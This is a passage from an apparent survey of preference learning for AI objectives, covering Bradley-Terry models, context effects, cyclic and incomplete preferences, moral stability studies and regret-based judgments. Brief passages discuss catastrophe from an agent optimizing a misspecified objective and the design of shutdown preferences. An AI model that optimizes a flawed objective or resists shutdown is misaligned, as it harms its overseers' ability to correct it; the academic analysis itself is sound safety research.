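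Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine the extreme case of a highly capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the results of acting without any information and of optimizing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Under their conditions, acting at random is safe, but an agent that knows its environment well and optimizes an imperfect objective produces a catastrophe. Avoiding this by improving the objective would take an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Each answer provides at most one bit if the choices are binary and the questions do not depend on those preferences.

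Their theorem applies to an agent that finds the best policy for its objective, which today's training methods do not guarantee. It covers misspecification in general, so adding interactions would help only by bringing the objective closer to the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes. For the systems in the experiments above, a comparable limit would be to stop training once the highest-scoring replies no longer win comparisons with people.

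## Choices that fit no stable utility function

A utility function gives each option a number that depends only on the option's attributes, not on the other options available, when the person answers or how the question is worded. This is true even when the attributes interact. People's choices sometimes do depend on these other factors, and a developer who fits a model with interactions to such choices may mistake an effect of the alternatives, timing or wording for an interaction between attributes.

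### A third option that shifts the first two

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) describes a choice between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. The organizer then adds a second London trip, identical to the first but without the coffee. The first London trip dominates the second, meaning it is better in one respect and worse in none. If 40% of people now choose London with coffee, the new trip has shifted choices between the original two. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

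For menus of any size, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A chosen) = e^(u(A)) / Σ e^(u(X)), summed over all options X on the menu

The share choosing London with coffee divided by the share choosing Paris is therefore e^(u(London) − u(Paris)), whatever else is on the menu, as Luce's choice axiom requires. That ratio was 3 to 7 before the organizer added a third trip, so if anyone chooses the new trip, both original shares must fall by the same proportion. Other noise distributions and populations with mixed tastes can change the ratio, but they cannot raise London's share above 30%. Adding a third trip cannot make someone who perceives Paris as better than London with coffee choose London, unless it changes how they perceive the first two trips. No fixed utility function, additive or not, can explain the rise to 40%.

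A menu effect can be undetectable from choices between two options. In Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, which De Peuter and colleagues used for comparison, the weight of each attribute shifts with the average attributes of the options on the menu. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 + 2 × (average detail) and detail has a weight of −1 + 2 × (average correctness). Detail then has a weight of 1 when both replies are correct and −1 when both are wrong. For all six pairs of replies in the running example, this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the fixed utility 1 + c − d + 2cd.

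The two models make different predictions for menus of three. If the weight of detail depends on the menu's average correctness, adding the wrong, short reply to the two correct ones lowers that average to ⅔ and the weight to ⅓. The person then chooses the correct, detailed reply 1.4 times as often as the correct, short one. With an interaction in the utility function, the ratio would stay at 2.7. A developer who has asked only about pairs cannot tell which model is right.

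De Peuter and colleagues fitted a model in which people have stable utilities but perceive them imprecisely. A person has a noisy impression of each option's utility and also judges, attribute by attribute, which of two options is better or whether they are about equal. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility given all this information. London with coffee clearly beats plain London, and a person who is unsure of the values can reasonably treat that as evidence in favour of London with coffee. Exact predictions take too long to compute, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They also built a version with the context-dependent weights added.

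They compared the models on four sets of human choices, using linear utilities throughout. The table gives the total log loss on held-out choices, where lower is better:

| Choices | Options per menu | Bradley-Terry | Context-dependent weights | Noisy comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
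| Rental homes | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best model in each row improves on Bradley-Terry by 2% to 6%. The experimenters designed the menus of hotels and rental homes to produce context effects, so ordinary menus might show smaller gains. Participants compared voting districts two at a time and chose the more compact one, so the gain from context-dependent weights there could instead come from interactions or nonlinear effects within each district's utility. No model in the comparison included such terms.

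A second test is more relevant to AI objectives, because a system needs the person's utilities rather than a forecast of their choices. Small groups had also ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the fitted utilities reproduced those rankings. Bradley-Terry scored 0.16, context-dependent weights 0.29 and noisy comparisons 0.62. The combined model, which had predicted the choices best, scored 0.53, which was not significantly different from 0.62. All the context models needed a penalty or prior assumptions to limit their context effects.

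### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a person chooses the more accurate of two replies, unless their accuracy differs by 10 percentage points or less, in which case the person chooses the shorter one. Reply A is 90% accurate and 300 words long, B is 80% accurate and 200 words long, and C is 70% accurate and 100 words long. The person chooses B over A and C over B because each is shorter, but A over C because A is much more accurate. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, since it would need u(B) > u(A) > u(C) > u(B).

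If the developer asks only two of the three questions, the cycle disappears from the data, and the answers may suggest a non-additive preference instead. Without the comparison of B and C, the order is B, A, C, with the balanced reply first. This looks like a positive interaction between accuracy and brevity, or like diminishing returns. Without the comparison of A and B, the order is A, C, B, with the balanced reply last, which suggests the opposite interaction.

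We can check the three answers together by adding their log-odds. Under a logistic link and any utility function, including one with interactions within an option, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero because each utility is added once and subtracted once. A wrong link function or a mixed population can also make the sum differ from zero, so a nonzero sum does not prove that any individual's preferences are cyclic.

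Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a general preference model that can represent cycles. It gives each reply a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per reply, the formula is

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the replies reverses the sign. If the second number is 1 for every reply, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if three replies have the numbers (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each wins with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. With longer lists of numbers, the formula adds up several terms of this kind, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per reply are enough to represent any pattern of log-odds among k replies.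 The network processes each reply once, whereas models that process two replies side by side need a separate pass for every pair.

To test the general preference model on cycles, the researchers constructed four datasets from UltraFeedback with cyclic preferences, such as honesty beating truthfulness, truthfulness beating helpfulness and helpfulness beating honesty. The model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. Any utility function must get at least one comparison in a cycle of three wrong, so a Bradley-Terry model could score at most about 67%. Because the researchers built the cycles into the data, the experiment shows only that the new model can learn cycles when they exist.

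On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each test item has only one preferred and one rejected reply, so these gains do not show that cycles mattered. The researchers also used both kinds of model to train Llama-3 8B. In all twelve comparisons, an AI judge preferred Llama's replies to a fixed competitor's more often when Llama was trained with the general preference model. Those replies were also longer, and after a correction for length, the general preference model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this work by separating preferences into a transitive part, which a score can represent, and a cyclic part.

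When preferences are cyclic, "the best reply" may not exist. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative goal from game theory, which is to find the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(a reply from π beats a reply from π′)

In the rock-paper-scissors example, a policy that always gives the same reply loses 70% of the time to one that always gives the reply that beats it. A policy that gives each of the three replies equally often wins half the time against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more. If one reply beats every other, the solution is to always give that reply.

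Their training method works towards this kind of solution in rounds. In each round, the language model writes several replies to a prompt, the preference model compares each with the others, and training makes replies with a high average score more probable. In theory, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches a solution to the game scored by log-odds instead of win rates, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

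A mixed policy can be a poor answer if the cycle comes from pooling different people. Suppose a third of users rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. The majority preferences form a cycle, and a policy that picks each reply equally often gives each user their favourite a third of the time. A system that could tell the users apart would give everyone their favourite every time.

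### Options that a person cannot rank

Preference datasets usually require people to choose one option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person may be unable to compare some options, and so picks arbitrarily and may pick differently next time. They prove that this person's choices appear irrational if a system assumes complete preferences, meaning that the person either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good.

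They propose dropping that assumption. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. A is better than B if every function in the set ranks A higher, and the two are unranked if the functions disagree. Robust ordinal regression, described earlier, uses the same rule to handle a lack of data, so asking more questions can resolve the disagreement. With incomplete preferences, more questions will not resolve it, because the person's own preferences don't rank the two options.

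When a person chooses repeatedly between the same two options, incomparability looks like indifference, since they choose each option about half the time. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. If the person is indifferent between A and B, they should choose a slightly better A more than half the time, but if they find A and B incomparable, their choice can stay arbitrary.

Forced choices between incomparable patients can also make two features appear to interact. Suppose that a person on a hospital committee prefers patients who would gain more years of life, and prefers patients with a dependent, but picks at random when these preferences conflict. A patient with no dependents who would gain 30 years then wins half the time against a patient with a dependent, whether that patient would gain 20 years or 10. A utility function can fit this only if 20 and 10 years are equally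 good for patients with a dependent. But the person clearly favours more years among patients without dependents, so in the fitted model life years will matter only for those patients. A direct comparison of the two patients with dependents would reveal the error. Fitting the two-stage model to one participant's kidney choices produced the same interaction. Incomparability is a less likely explanation there, because about a third of that participant's questions would have compared patients with equal numbers of dependents.

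When options are unranked, an AI system has a reason to ask the person about them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot will leave decisions to that person only if it represents its uncertainty about their utility. They also examine preferences about shutting an agent down. If preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the agent's task, utility is additive, and the agent cannot be both useful and reliable in shutting down. Their solution needs an interaction between shutdown and the person's request, because shutdown is good when the person has asked for it and bad otherwise. It also makes the preferences lexicographic, with shutdown instructions taking absolute priority over the task.

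### Moral choices that change between sessions

The kidney choices analysed earlier come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which collected them over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six comparisons, with the patients and their attributes in a new order. Stability is how often a participant made their more frequent choice in a repeated comparison, so it cannot be lower than 50%. The analysis included 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

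Participants' answers were at least 99% stable on comparisons where nearly everyone agreed. On the comparisons meant to be controversial, average stability was 90% to 95% in Study One and 86% to 88% in Study Two. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed an answer to any of these six comparisons. According to the paper's summary, people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial comparisons, which is more than the 5% to 14% implied by these averages.

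Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the changed answers. In Study Two, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one comparison. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back less than 2% of the time. Answers were less stable when a linear model fitted to the participant's answers gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial comparisons). The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern for a person with fixed utilities and random errors, so changed answers alone are not evidence of changed preferences.

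The researchers therefore also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Logistic regressions fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed on 85% of pairs in Study One and 83% in Study Two. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, agreement was 90% and 89%. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. But a real person with fixed utilities and random errors would also fall short of an error-free simulation. A fairer baseline would simulate choices from each person's fitted model, including its noise.

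*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) is a larger follow-up with eight patient attributes and up to five sessions. 404 people completed at least three sessions. It repeats six comparisons twice within each session as well as across sessions. Inconsistent answers within a session are more likely to be noise, so any additional inconsistency between sessions is better evidence that people have changed their minds.

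Real changes of mind can produce a false interaction if the questions change too. Suppose a person values detail at +1 in the first week and −1 in the second. In the first week, an active learner asks 80% of its questions about correct replies, and in the second, it asks 80% about wrong replies. The pooled answers then show an interaction of 1.1 between detail and correctness, for the same reason as in the earlier example of experts and medical prompts. Spreading each type of question evenly over the sessions prevents this.

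### When people answer a different question

A person can have stable preferences and still answer a question other than the one the developer has in mind. In robotics and games, people often compare short clips of behaviour. Most learning methods assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. An alternative is that they judge the decisions in the clip by their regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best available one:

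regret = Σ [best value attainable before the step − best value attainable after choosing that action]

where the second value includes the reward for the step itself.

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is ten moves away. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none. The sums of rewards are −1 and −3, so the first clip is better by 2. But the best total from the start is 50 − 10 = 40, and after the detour the vehicle can reach only −1 + 50 − 13 = 36, so the first clip has a regret of 4. The second has a regret of 0.

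If a person chooses between clips by regret but the developer assumes they choose by summed reward, the fitted reward has to match a choice in which two coins made a clip worse. It may treat coins as valuable on the direct route and worthless elsewhere, although every coin is worth exactly one point.

Instead of changing the model to fit the answers, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the answers to fit the model. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game like this one, so that they could check which rule each person's answers followed, then tested several interventions against control groups:

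| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward | Closer to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's sum or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who knew the rewards would not need to learn them. Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Judging by the graphs, the reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. The exception was training people to use summed reward.

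When the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, regret and the change in expected return were no longer equivalent. The question about better decision-making again had no significant effect. The researchers added a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to move answers towards the change in expected return, but it moved them significantly only towards regret. The significance levels may be too optimistic because the groups were small and the statistical tests compared individual answers, of which each person gave about 50.

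In the experiment that switched games, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward. This suggests that people judge clips of behaviour more naturally by regret than by summed reward, which is the usual assumption. The difference matters less for single replies from a language model, which have only one step, but it could matter for agents that work through long tasks.

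### Which patterns should the objective copy?

A developer who finds a regularity in someone's choices still has to decide whether a system should reproduce it. Cousins and colleagues argue that a model should follow people's own reasoning when the stakes are high. Kidney allocation has no correct answer to check a model against, so people can assess the model only by understanding how it decides. People also expect an AI system to justify moral decisions as a person would. One participant in the interviews about kidney allocation worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might set different priorities. For online recommendations, the researchers accept that accurate predictions may be enough.

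The argument for removing some patterns is that people use them as shortcuts to save effort, but a computer doesn't get tired. Copying a shortcut into an objective would repeat its errors in every case the system decides. De Peuter and colleagues therefore treat the attraction effect as part of the process of choosing and keep it out of the utility function. Cousins and colleagues agree in part, and would exclude framing biases that harm people's judgement and heuristics that come from decision fatigue. They suggest using their two-stage model to find such a rule and replace it with one the user specifies.

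The harder cases are rules that could be either a shortcut or a principle. Someone who ignores whether a patient has one dependent child or three may want to save effort, or may believe that all patients with dependent children have an equal claim. Both reasons lead to the same choices. A developer who removes the rule may replace the person's moral view with their own, while one who keeps it may build a system that treats a shortcut as a value. Shortcuts are also not always less accurate, since ignoring some information can keep a person from being misled by it.

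Researchers can investigate by repeating the choice. If a rule appears only late in long sessions and disappears after a rest, fatigue is a likely cause. If the rule persists, that is weaker evidence that it is a value, because a bias can be just as stable. Researchers can also vary something the person considers irrelevant, such as the order of the patients, the wording or the presence of a dominated option. If a pattern depends on any of these, there is little reason to include it in the objective.

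The developer can also show the person the fitted rule and ask for an explanation. A person might justify an interaction between detail and correctness by saying, "More detail in a wrong answer gives me more false claims to believe." Few people would defend choosing London because a worse trip to London was available. But people's explanations do not always match how they choose. The developer can go further by asking the person to reflect on a conflict in their own answers, such as a cycle, and revise whichever answer they like. The revised answers may still depend on how the developer presents the conflict, as the experiments with reworded questions suggest.

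If the results of these tests conflict, the developer can apply the abstention method described earlier to two utility functions, one that includes the disputed rule and one that leaves it out. The person then decides the cases where the two functions give different results.
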